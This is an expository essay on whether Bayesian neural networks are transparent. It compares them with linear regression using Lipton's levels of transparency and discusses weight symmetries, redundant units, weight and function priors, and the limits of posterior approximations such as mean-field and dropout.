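# Transparency of Bayesian neural networks and other models that carry uncertainty estimates

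## What makes a model transparent, and how linear regression and Bayesian neural networks differ

A neural network passes its inputs through successive layers of simple calculations. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and training tunes them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training an ordinary network produces one value for each weight, so the network gives one prediction for any input. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights, which covers many plausible settings, some more probable than others. Averaging the predictions from these settings gives the BNN's prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is.

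A clinician who has to act on a predicted risk of 30% has good reason to want to know how uncertain that prediction is. Providing this information is separate from being transparent, which means how far a person can understand how a model works from the model itself. Linear regression, the usual example of a transparent model, is understandable whether it comes with a full account of its uncertainty or none at all, while a neural network is hard to understand in both cases.

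### Three levels of transparency

People use the word "transparent" loosely. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) defines transparency as the openness of a model's structure and data to outside scrutiny. By that standard, a BNN is transparent once its developers publish the weights and the data, even if nobody can explain what any of the weights does. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) introduces a more demanding vocabulary, which later surveys have borrowed. Lipton objected that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he set out to separate its different meanings. He distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from the model after training. He looks for transparency in the whole model, in its parts and in the algorithm that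 trains it.

*Simulatability* is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a model can be large even when each prediction takes little work. For example, a balanced decision tree with 1,023 nodes needs only nine yes-or-no questions to reach a prediction for a patient. Whether that tree is simulatable depends on whether the person wants to follow one prediction or hold the whole tree in mind.

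*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and step of the model to have a meaning of its own. For example, a node of a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. If nobody can say what a feature measures, its coefficient does not help explain the model.

Lipton defines *algorithmic transparency* as an understanding of how the training procedure behaves, such as being able to prove that it will reach a unique solution even on a new dataset. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) uses the term more loosely, for the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. Its example is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which finds the stored cases most similar to a new one and copies their label. A BNN might meet this looser definition, because the way it turns its distribution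 over weights into a prediction can be written in one line, although Belle and Papantonis place multi-layer neural networks outside all three levels of transparency. Lipton's definition is harder for a BNN to meet, because it concerns training, the part of a BNN whose behaviour is hardest to guarantee.

A *post-hoc explanation* is information drawn from a trained model about its output, and it need not show how the model works. It might be a heat map marking the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, a list of similar past cases, or a sentence of justification written by a second model. Lipton points out that humans are interpretable only in this sense, since people may well decide by one process and explain by another. Post-hoc methods can explain an opaque model without reducing its accuracy, but the explanation can be plausible and wrong. A model trained to imitate the reasons people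 give will produce reasons of that kind whether or not they describe the decision. Heat maps are also valid only locally, and changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

These distinctions are a reason not to sort whole families of models into readable and unreadable. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, trace this sorting to an earlier survey, which held that decision trees and rule learners are inherently easy to interpret and that neural networks and k-nearest neighbours are very hard to interpret. Belle and Papantonis, however, class k-nearest neighbours as transparent and hold that it can meet any of the three levels under the right conditions. Both views are defensible, because the method is simple to state but can depend on thousands of stored cases and an obscure measure of similarity. Silva and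 colleagues take Lipton's argument to mean that designers have to work for interpretability and cannot secure it just by choosing a type of model.

### Linear regression against each level

Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features,

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d ,$$

where the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ come from the training data. Hsieh and colleagues illustrate transparency with a regression of this sort that predicts a house's price from its area, location and age.

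A linear regression with three numerical features is simulatable, because a person can compute its prediction with three multiplications and three additions. With five thousand features, the calculation would take days, and the person could no longer grasp the model as a whole. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, and remarks that one with enough features could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same reasoning makes the lasso appealing, because this variant of regression sets many coefficients to exactly zero and leaves a shorter sum.

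The house-price model is also decomposable. The coefficient on area is the change in predicted price for one more square metre, with location and age held fixed. Lipton mentions that the credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for choosing logistic regression, a close relative of linear regression that predicts a probability. FICO's features are things like the number of late payments, which anyone can understand. But a linear model often performs well only after someone has combined and transformed the raw measurements by hand, and the coefficient on such a heavily engineered feature may have no plain meaning. Lipton cites his own earlier work with clinical time series, in which linear models could approach the accuracy of a recurrent neural network (a network that reads a sequence step by step) only with heavily engineered features. A linear model's inputs can therefore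 be harder to understand than a neural network's, which are usually close to the raw data.

A coefficient can mislead even when every feature is meaningful, because it describes an association given the other features in the model and can change sign when features are added or removed. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weakened immune system. A person may correctly understand what a coefficient of +0.3 for vaccination means within the model and still wrongly conclude that vaccines raise the risk of flu.

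Linear regression does best on algorithmic transparency. The usual training criterion, the sum of squared errors, forms a bowl with a single lowest point when plotted against the coefficients, provided no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. If a dataset lists floor area in both square metres and square feet, for example, infinitely many pairs of coefficients give identical predictions. Lipton calls linear regression's advantage over deep networks uncontroversial. He writes that the optimisation procedures for networks are powerful, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

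Linear regression therefore largely deserves its reputation for transparency on one level. On the other two levels, its transparency depends on the model having few features and on those features being meaningful.

### Priors, posteriors and the Bayesian neural network

The Bayesian approach applies to linear models and neural networks alike. Write $w$ for all the adjustable numbers of a model (the coefficients of a regression or the weights of a network) and $D$ for the training data. The modeller begins with a *prior* $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before the training data are taken into account. The model also supplies a likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, the probability of the observed outcomes if the weights were $w$. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after the data:

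$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'} .$$

Bayes' rule shifts probability toward settings of the weights that fit the data well. Its denominator, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network.

To predict the outcome $y_*$ for a new input $x_*$, the Bayesian method does not pick the best single $w$. It averages over all of them, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the *predictive distribution*:

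$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

In practice software usually draws a number of settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from an approximation to the posterior, computes the prediction under each and takes the average. A BNN is what results when the model inside these formulas is a neural network. With one hidden layer of $H$ units, for instance, the network computes

$$f(x; w) = c + \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_h\, g(a_h \cdot x + b_h),$$

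where $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $w$ collects all the $a_h$, $b_h$, $v_h$ and $c$. The posterior covers all of these numbers jointly.

Deep ensembles and Gaussian processes provide information similar to that from BNNs. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starts, and the user interprets disagreement among them as uncertainty. Because it requires no explicit prior, it is simple to build, but it is unclear how closely the disagreement matches a posterior. A Gaussian process has no weights and places a distribution directly on functions, using a rule for how similar the outputs at any two inputs should be. The plausible functions nearly agree close to the training data and differ more further away.

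The predictions of all these models are subject to two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, which more data of the same kind would not remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned, and researchers usually describe it as shrinking with more data.

### A posterior that a person can read

Bayesian linear regression shows how much a reader can get from a posterior when the model underneath is simple. Take one feature $x$, centred so that its average over the training data is zero, and the model

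$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon ,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Suppose the posterior variance is 0.04 for the intercept and 0.01 for the slope, with no covariance between them. These are realistic values. Under a flat prior, 25 training points whose feature has a standard deviation of 2 produce exactly these numbers: the intercept's variance is 1/25, and the slope's variance is one divided by the sum of the squared feature values, or 1/100.

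The variance of the predictive distribution at any $x$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = 0.04 + 0.01\,x^2 + 1 .$$

At $x = 1$ this comes to 0.04 + 0.01 + 1 = 1.05, and at $x = 10$ to 0.04 + 1 + 1 = 2.04. So about 95% of outcomes should fall within 2.0 of the predicted value at $x = 1$ and within 2.8 of it at $x = 10$.

A person can explain each term in the variance. The 1 is noise in the outcome, the 0.04 is uncertainty about the overall height of the line, and $0.01x^2$ is uncertainty about its slope. The slope term grows with distance from the centre of the data because a small error in the slope moves the line more the farther out you go. It accounts for less than 1% of the variance at $x = 1$ and almost half at $x = 10$, which is five standard deviations from the centre.

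The formula is also some guide to what to do about the uncertainty. Four times as many observations with the same spread would cut the variances of the intercept and slope to 0.01 and 0.0025, and the predictive variance at $x = 10$ would fall from 2.04 to 1.26. Keeping to 25 observations and doubling their spread along $x$ would do nearly as well, at 1.29. No amount of such data would bring it below 1. (All of this assumes that the relationship stays straight out to $x = 10$. If it bends somewhere beyond the data, 2.04 is too small, and nothing in the formula gives a warning.)

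The example is simple partly because of the centring. Without it, the intercept and slope would generally covary, and the variance would contain a further term, $2x\,\mathrm{Cov}(\beta_0, \beta_1)$. More features add more such terms. In general, the predictive variance is $x^{\top} \Sigma x + \sigma^2$, where $x$ now includes a 1 for the intercept, $\Sigma$ holds the posterior variances and covariances of the coefficients, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The number of distinct entries in $\Sigma$ grows from three with one feature and an intercept to 231 with twenty features and an intercept. A Bayesian linear regression therefore stops being simulatable with fewer features than an ordinary one, at least for somebody who wants to check the uncertainty by hand as well as the prediction.

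Training, on the other hand, becomes if anything better behaved. With the noise variance known and a normal prior of mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ on each coefficient, the posterior is itself normal, with

$$\Sigma = \left( \frac{X^{\top}X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2} \right)^{-1} \quad \text{and mean} \quad m = \frac{\Sigma X^{\top} y}{\sigma^2} ,$$

where $X$ is the table of training features (with a column of ones for the intercept), $y$ now lists the training outcomes and $I$ is the identity matrix. Anyone with the same data and the same prior gets the same answer. The prior even settles the case of the floor area listed twice, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

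### Four cases

It helps now to compare four models: a linear regression and a neural network, each with and without a posterior.

A linear regression without a posterior is a short list of coefficients that a person can read, but the list doesn't show how far to rely on a prediction. Adding a posterior provides that information without changing what the coefficients mean. Each variance is also interpretable, because it measures the uncertainty about one identifiable quantity, such as the price of an additional square metre. Statisticians routinely report standard errors next to the coefficients, and a regression with standard errors already carries an uncertainty estimate, so for this comparison it is closer to the Bayesian version.

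A small neural network with ten inputs, fifty hidden units and one output has 601 weights. Ordinary training produces neither a readable calculation nor an estimate of the uncertainty about those weights. A network that sorts inputs into classes does output a probability for each class, but that probability comes from one setting of the weights and ignores all the other settings that fit the data about as well. A BNN takes those other settings into account, but it adds numbers and computation. Even the crudest common approximation, an independent bell curve for each weight, doubles the list to 1,202 numbers, and averaging a prediction over a hundred sampled settings means running the network a hundred times. The user gets a predictive variance, as with the regression at $x = 10$, but without a breakdown like 0.04 + 1 + 1, in which each term belongs to a part of the model that a person can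 name.

The posterior changes what the user learns about uncertainty, but how much of the model the user can read depends mostly on whether it is a linear model or a network. Lipton's scheme treats a margin of error as something else a model can convey, separate from transparency, though one could argue that a model is more open if it provides one. The margin is useful, but a person can know the correct uncertainty of a prediction without knowing how the model arrived at either the prediction or its uncertainty.

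However, one sentence in Lipton's essay seems to treat BNNs as interpretable. Discussing researchers who hope that a readable model will suggest causes, he cites *An empirical study of machine learning techniques for affect recognition* (Liu, Rani and Sarkar, 2005), a conference paper on how a robot might infer a person's emotional state from physiological signals. He describes the paper as emphasising regression trees and Bayesian neural networks on the grounds that they are interpretable.

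This is very probably a mistake for Bayesian *networks*. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in *Communications of the ACM*, keeps the phrase but cites a 2006 journal article with the same title as the 2005 conference paper. That article compares k-nearest neighbours, regression trees, a Bayesian network and support vector machines, and includes no neural network. Since the article and the conference paper share a title, a subject and most of their authors, the conference paper in all likelihood used a Bayesian network too.

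The names differ by one word, and the models have little in common. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are named variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. Each node has a probability distribution given the nodes that point to it, and multiplying these together gives the joint distribution of all the variables:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i) .$$

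*Bayesian network approach to building an affective module* (2026) models variables such as a driver's mental load and active fatigue, and estimates the probability of these states from physiological and demographic information. Someone who doubts the model can find the node for fatigue and dispute an arrow connecting it to another variable. The hidden units of a BNN have no names to look up. "Bayesian" in a BNN refers to the distribution over weights, whereas a Bayesian network has a distribution over the variables themselves, and the numbers that define it may all be fixed.

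Belle and Papantonis class Bayesian networks as transparent and think they can satisfy all three levels of transparency, though obscure features or a complicated graph may leave them with only algorithmic transparency. A reader could easily misapply this verdict to BNNs, because the survey's comparison table lists Bayesian networks as "Bayesian Models", in a row that treats simulatability as attainable. The accompanying text describes graphs of variables, so BNNs belong in the separate row for multi-layer neural networks, which marks every level "not applicable".

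The table below applies Lipton's levels to the four cases. The entries for the BNN depend on the symmetries of its weights (many different weight settings compute the same function) and on the approximations used in place of its exact posterior.

| | Linear regression, no posterior | Bayesian linear regression | Neural network, no posterior | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulatability** | Yes, with few features | Yes, with few features; covariances lower the limit | Only for very small networks | No, apart from toy examples |
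| **Decomposability** | Yes, if each feature has a meaning | Yes, on the same condition; the variances have meanings too | Often for the inputs, not for the weights | Often for the inputs, not for the weights or their variances |
| **Algorithmic transparency** | Yes: one solution, unless features duplicate each other | Yes: an exact posterior, given a normal prior and known noise variance | No | No, for the methods in practical use |

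## Why the weights of a Bayesian neural network cannot be read like regression coefficients

Each coefficient in the house-price regression belongs to one named feature, but the hidden units of a neural network have no fixed roles. Training gives each unit a role, and a different unit could have taken that role without changing any prediction. A *weight symmetry* is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. A posterior over weights covers all of these equivalent settings, so its spread combines real uncertainty about the function with variation that has no effect on the output.

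### A network with two units

The effect is already visible in a network with one input, two hidden units and no intercepts. The units use the rectified linear function (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(a_1 x, 0) + v_2 \max(a_2 x, 0).$$

Suppose unit A's input and output weights are both 1, and unit B's are both −1. When $x$ is positive, A contributes $x$ and B contributes 0. When $x$ is negative, A contributes 0 and B contributes $-\max(-x, 0) = x$. The network therefore computes $f(x) = x$.

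The order of the two units does not affect the network's output. The weights $(a_1, v_1, a_2, v_2) = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$ give the same function, so they fit any dataset equally well, and a prior that treats the two units alike gives them equal density. Suppose the posterior puts half its mass on each ordering. Every weight is then 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a regression, those numbers would mean that the analyst doesn't know even the sign of an effect. Here the function is known exactly. Both orderings predict 3 at $x = 3$, for example, so the prediction has no variance. Replacing each weight with its posterior mean would give a network with four zero weights, which outputs 0 for every input.

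The unit weights $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ together compute $f(x) = -x$, and when both orderings of the units are equally probable, each of the four weights is again 1 or −1 with probability one half. Separate plots of the four weights are therefore the same for a rising line and a falling one. The joint distributions differ, since $a_1$ and $v_1$ are always equal for the rising line and always opposite for the falling one.

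*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) derives the general result that all weights within a layer have the same marginal distribution, which is the distribution of one weight with all the others averaged out. This follows from writing the posterior as a mixture in which every ordering of the units is equally probable. The paper illustrates the result with 10,000 trained copies of a small network with two hidden units. In a plot of one output weight against the other, the main cluster appears twice, as a pair of mirror images.

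For the first layer, the result holds separately for each input, because reordering the units doesn't reorder the inputs. The weights from age to the hidden units all share one distribution, which can differ from the one shared by the weights from blood pressure. The network with ten inputs, fifty hidden units and 601 weights therefore has at most thirteen different curves: one for each input, one for the intercepts of the hidden units, one for the output weights and one for the output's own intercept. A plot of the weight from age to unit 17 would look the same for any other hidden unit, so it can't show what unit 17 does. In practice, a plot from a single sampling run may well show differences between units, because samplers rarely move from one ordering to another (there are 50!, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$, of them). But the numbering then depends on where the run started, and unit 17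 may have another role in the next run.

ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's input weights by any positive number $c$ and dividing its output weight by $c$ changes nothing, because

$$\frac{v}{c}\max(c\,a x, 0) = v \max(a x, 0).$$

A ReLU unit with no bias contributes the same amount to the network's output whether its incoming and outgoing weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. The size of a weight therefore doesn't measure its importance.

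A Gaussian prior centred on zero limits this freedom, since it makes large weights improbable. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows that among all rescalings of a unit, the prior favours the balanced one, with input and output weights of equal size. This preference is weak near balance. If each weight has prior variance 1, the prior practically rules out weights of 10 and 0.1, but its density at 1 and 1 is only about 11% higher than at 1.25 and 0.8. Ordinary training doesn't settle the scale either. Laurent and colleagues prove that exactly one rescaling of a network minimises the sum of its squared weights, but report that their small image classifiers never reached it, even though training penalised that sum.

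### Spread that no amount of data removes

Different orderings of the units correspond to separate points in weight space. Rügamer (2026) shows in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that the posterior does not shrink to those points alone, however much data is available, when the network has more units than the function needs, which is normal in practice.

Rügamer considers networks with one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU units and a Gaussian prior, and assumes that $M^*$ units are enough to represent the true function. If $M = M^*$, the most probable weights are unique up to the order of the units. He concludes that with unlimited data the posterior becomes a set of $M!$ equally probable spikes, one for each ordering. The predictive variance is then zero while the weights still have positive variance, as in the two-unit network.

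This conclusion seems slightly too strong. The settings (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8) compute the same function, so they fit every dataset equally well, and no amount of data changes the 11% difference in their density. With a prior of fixed width, some spread along the scaling direction should remain. Rügamer reports that the variance within a single ordering vanished in his simulations, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. Any remaining spread would strengthen his main point, though.

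That point concerns the case $M > M^*$. Rügamer proves that a wider network can compute the true function in only one way, apart from reordering and rescaling: each true unit is split into copies whose input weights point in the same direction, and any remaining units contribute nothing. If copy $m$ has a share $c_m$ of the true unit, with the shares adding up to 1, its input weights and output weight can each be the true unit's multiplied by $\sqrt{c_m}$. The copy then contributes $c_m$ times the true unit's output, so the copies together reproduce the unit, and every division into shares has the same likelihood. The squared weights also add up to the original sum, so every division has the same prior density. No further observation can therefore favour one division over another.

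For example, suppose that the true function is $\max(x, 0)$, which needs one unit with weights 1 and 1, and that the network has two. The units can have weights $(\sqrt{c}, \sqrt{c})$ and $(\sqrt{1-c}, \sqrt{1-c})$ for any $c$ between 0 and 1. To find how probable each $c$ is, Rügamer measures how much posterior mass lies in a thin tube around the set of equivalent settings and lets the tube shrink. The shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution for proportions) with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With one input this makes $c$ uniform. Each of the four weights then has mean 2/3 and variance

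$$E[c] - E[\sqrt{c}\,]^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{1}{18},$$

or a standard deviation of about 0.24, although the function is known perfectly.

The regression with floor area listed twice has a similar problem, because one combination of its two coefficients stays as uncertain as it was under the prior, no matter how much data there is. But the analyst can see the duplicate column and delete it. Deleting surplus units from a network would require knowing how many units the true function needs.

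Rügamer's theorem assumes that the network can represent the true function, that no network with fewer than $M^*$ units can do so, and that no two true units have input weights that are multiples of each other. The last condition excludes the two-unit network for $f(x) = x$, whose input weights are 1 and −1. The Dirichlet distribution also holds only for a fixed assignment of network units to true units. Rügamer argues that intercepts in the hidden layer can be treated as one more input. He expects splitting inside deeper networks as well, but these have further redundancies that his theory does not describe. A different prior could also change the distribution of the shares.

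The theory closely matches his simulations when its assumptions hold. He generated data from a network with five inputs and five true units, then fitted networks of 5 to 40 units to datasets of 64 to 16,384 observations. The sampled shares followed the predicted distribution for groups of 2 to 14 copies. With 40 units, uncertainty measured on the weights stayed almost constant as the number of observations grew, while uncertainty about the function fell.

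Another of his experiments shows that misreading the weights can cause practical problems. Elastic weight consolidation is a method for training a network on a second task without losing the first. It scores how important each weight seems for the first task and holds the important ones in place. In a network with 20 units where 5 would be enough, redundancy inflated these scores about sevenfold. Correcting for the redundancy reduced the error on the second task.

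In very wide networks, the posterior of a single weight may be almost the same as its prior. Kobialka and colleagues derive this for a network without the ReLU step, $f(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}\, x$, which is a straight line whose slope $\beta$ is a sum of $M$ products, one per hidden unit. Once the data have fixed the slope, each weight still has mean 0 and nearly its prior variance, and the covariance between the two weights of a unit is $\beta / M$. With a slope of 2 and a hundred units, that covariance is 0.02, which is too small to notice in a plot. A regression would report the slope as one coefficient, but in this posterior it is the sum of a hundred such covariances.

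Their experiments with deeper ReLU networks, some using 10 million posterior samples, gave less extreme results. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, but many in the first and last layers didn't. Strong correlations between weights also remained, so the networks had learned from the data. The information is in how the weights vary together, which a list of 601 means and variances leaves out.

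### What a prior on weights says about functions

The modeller chooses the prior and can write it in one line, so it might seem easier to read than the weights. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) claim in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that the prior over weights gives BNNs a limited form of built-in transparency, but they also call BNNs black boxes that offer no explanations of their own.

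Anyone can inspect the formula for a prior on a Bayesian neural network's weights, but it contains little to agree or disagree with. In the house-price regression, a prior on the coefficient for area is a claim about how much an extra square metre adds to the price. An estate agent could dispute that claim, but nobody has an opinion about the weight from a network's fourth input to unit 17. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) notes that modellers cannot ask experts for priors on the weights, because how to interpret the weights is an open research question. Modellers mostly use a Gaussian prior. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), they choose it for its well-studied mathematical properties, without theoretical evidence that it is better than the alternatives.

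The *Primer* also recalls that finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior is the same as training an ordinary network with a penalty on squared weights. So if this prior made a BNN transparent, it would make many ordinary networks transparent to the same degree, and hardly anyone would accept that. (Priors designed to switch off individual inputs are more informative, because inputs have names.)

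A prior on weights does imply a prior on functions, but the implication is hard to see from the formula. Take the one-input ReLU network without intercepts again, now with $H$ units, and give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of the function over the prior is 0 at every input. Each unit contributes a variance of $x^2/2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = \frac{H x^2}{2}.$$

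The standard deviation of the output at $x = 1$ is 5 with fifty units and 50 with five thousand. Widening the layer without changing the prior on each weight therefore makes typical outputs ten times larger, and the person doing it may not notice. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) calls this effect of weight priors on functions uncontrolled and treats it as a serious limitation of the whole approach.

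The usual remedy is to shrink the variance of the output weights in proportion to the width, to $s^2/H$. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s what happens when $H$ then goes to infinity. The output is a sum of many independent contributions, none of which dominates, so by the central limit theorem the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly normal. This makes the prior over functions a Gaussian process. Without intercepts, its covariance is

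$$K(x, x') = s^2\, E\left[\max(a x, 0)\,\max(a x', 0)\right],$$

where the average is over the prior for an input weight $a$. For the one-input network this comes to $s^2 x x'/2$ if $x$ and $x'$ have the same sign, and to 0 if they have opposite signs.

Now the prior is readable, and it is odd. The plausible functions are pairs of straight rays that meet at the origin with unrelated slopes, so the output at 1 fixes the output at 2 exactly but carries no information about the output at −1. A modeller can at least consider whether this suits the problem, which was not possible from "mean 0 and variance 1 for every weight".

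*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extends the idea to deep networks, where the covariance depends on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variances of the weights and intercepts. If the noise is Gaussian, the predictions follow from ordinary matrix calculations, much as in Bayesian linear regression. This improves algorithmic transparency, but it does so by removing the need to work with individual weights.

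Other work keeps the network finite and starts with a prior over functions. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior* proposes choosing a Gaussian process and tuning the weight prior until the network's functions resemble draws from it, and reports large improvements in performance over other priors. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) trains an ensemble of networks to match a chosen function prior and then examines their weights. The weights were correlated and not Gaussian, and reproducing the function prior depended mainly on keeping the correlations. A simple belief about functions can therefore imply a complicated prior over weights.

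Gaussian priors on weights may still be reasonable. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes an argument that they are sufficient and that modellers should express their assumptions through the network's architecture. It also cites evidence against them. With a Gaussian prior, artificially sharpening the posterior sometimes improves predictions, which should not happen if the model is right. Kobialka and colleagues partly defend Gaussian priors on the grounds that they respect several of the network's symmetries. That may be a good reason to use one, but it depends on the weights being interchangeable, so it can hardly support Bykov and colleagues' claim. Any transparency the prior provides comes from working out what it implies about the functions the network computes.

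### Fixing the order and scale of the units

The modeller can handle symmetries by convention, imposing an order and scale on units that have no natural one. Laurent and colleagues do this by rescaling every unit to a standard size and sorting the units. *Numerical Generalized Randomized HMC processes for restricted domains* (2023) builds similar restrictions into the prior of a one-hidden-layer network, and *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) fixes some weights as constants so that only one of the equivalent orderings remains.

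This works completely for the two-unit network. If the first unit must have the larger input weight, it is always A, every weight has variance 0, and the means give the right network. A person can see from the weights that A handles positive inputs, B handles negative ones, and each passes its input through unchanged.

The same treatment does not resolve split units. In the network for $\max(x, 0)$ with one surplus unit, fixing both input weights at 1 and putting the larger output weight first leaves output weights of $c$ and $1 - c$. The larger one is uniform between 1/2 and 1, however much data there is. Merging units that point in the same direction would solve this too, but with a finite dataset the copies point in slightly different directions, and someone has to decide which ones count as the same. Sorting has a similar weakness because two units with nearly equal sorting values can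 swap order between posterior samples.

Large networks that are plausible under the posterior can also compute different functions, and renumbering their units cannot remove that difference. Laurent and colleagues trained a thousand copies of a standard image classifier and compared the predictions of pairs of them. They found no sign that any two had learned nearly the same function, and they suggest that the posterior is orders of magnitude more complex than symmetries alone would explain. Independently trained networks are only a stand-in for samples from the true posterior, however. If two plausible networks solve the problem differently, unit 17 of one may have no counterpart in the other.

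Finally, a weight with a known place and a narrow posterior can still lack a meaning of its own. In the network with ten inputs, a hidden unit takes a weighted sum of age, blood pressure and eight other features, and contributes only when that sum passes a threshold. The quantity closest to a regression coefficient is the change in the output for a small change in input $j$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{h\,:\,a_h \cdot x + b_h > 0} v_h\, a_{hj} .$$

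The sum covers only the units that are active at $x$, so the effect of age can differ from one patient to the next. This slope depends only on the function the network computes, so symmetries don't change it. In the two-unit network, it equals 1 under both orderings at every input except zero. A BNN gives this slope a posterior, which a person can interpret much as they would a coefficient's, though only for one patient at a time.

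## How the distribution over weights is approximated, and what the approximation hides

A posterior over the slope for one patient is only as accurate as the posterior over weights it is computed from. In Bayesian linear regression, a short formula gives the posterior over weights exactly. No such formula exists for a neural network, so software computes an approximation, and the variances a user sees come from that approximation. A BNN therefore has algorithmic transparency only if someone knows how far the approximation is from the exact posterior.

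### Fitting a simpler distribution

The *Laplace approximation* starts with ordinary training, which finds a setting $\hat{w}$ at a peak of the posterior. It then measures how sharply the log posterior curves at that peak and uses a normal distribution with the same curvature:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat{w}, H^{-1}), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(w \mid D)\Big|_{w = \hat{w}} .$$

This approximation is exact for linear regression with a normal prior and known noise variance. For a network, it covers the neighbourhood of one peak and omits all the others. It can fail even near that peak. In the network for $\max(x, 0)$ with one surplus unit, the equally good settings form an arc. The curvature along the arc is zero, so $H$ has no inverse. Software can substitute a simplified curvature matrix that always has an inverse, but the approximation is still centred on one point and does not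 bend to follow the arc. $H$ is also large, with 180,901 distinct entries for the network with 601 weights, so many implementations keep only part of the matrix or treat only the last layer.

*Mean-field variational inference* gives each weight an independent normal distribution. It adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a measure of mismatch that heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none. The approximation leaves out all correlations between weights, which contain much of a network's information.

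Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that for linear regression the mean-field approximation can make predictions too uncertain as well as overconfident, which is the usual concern. They can compare the mean-field and exact posteriors exactly, because the mean-field variance of each coefficient is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the exact posterior covariance.

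The regression with floor area listed twice shows the effect. Put both columns in the same units, so that $x_1 = x_2$ for every house, and let the noise variance and both prior variances be 1 and the squared values in each column sum to 100. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 100 \\ 100 & 101 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the mean-field variance of each coefficient is 1/101. For an ordinary house with $x = (1, 1)$, the exact variance of the prediction, leaving out noise, is 2/201, or about 0.010. Mean-field gives 2/101, or 0.020, which is twice as much. For a house whose two entries disagree, say $x = (1, -1)$ through a typing error, the exact variance is 2 and mean-field still gives 0.020. The approximation is too unsure about houses like those in the data and a hundred times too sure about the strange one. With fifty copies of the column in place of two, it would overstate the variance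 for ordinary houses almost fiftyfold.

Odgers and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with a prior equally wide in every direction, mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact value. In networks the problem may be worse. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments of Variational Bayesian Linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that in networks without a nonlinear step, the best variational approximation leaves every hidden unit inactive beyond a certain network width. As the network gets wider, its predictions return to the prior. A user could easily mistake the resulting wide error bars for caution, when the approximation has in fact discarded the data.

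*Monte Carlo dropout* requires little change to ordinary dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. The Monte Carlo version also switches off random units at prediction time and uses the spread of predictions over repeated runs as the measure of uncertainty. A unit with output weight $v$ and activation $g$, dropped with probability $p$, contributes a variance of $p(1-p)v^2g^2$. The modeller usually chooses $p$, and the formula has no term for the amount of data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that in linear models with a fixed dropout rate and penalty, this uncertainty does not fall as the dataset grows, whereas the uncertainty of the exact posterior does.

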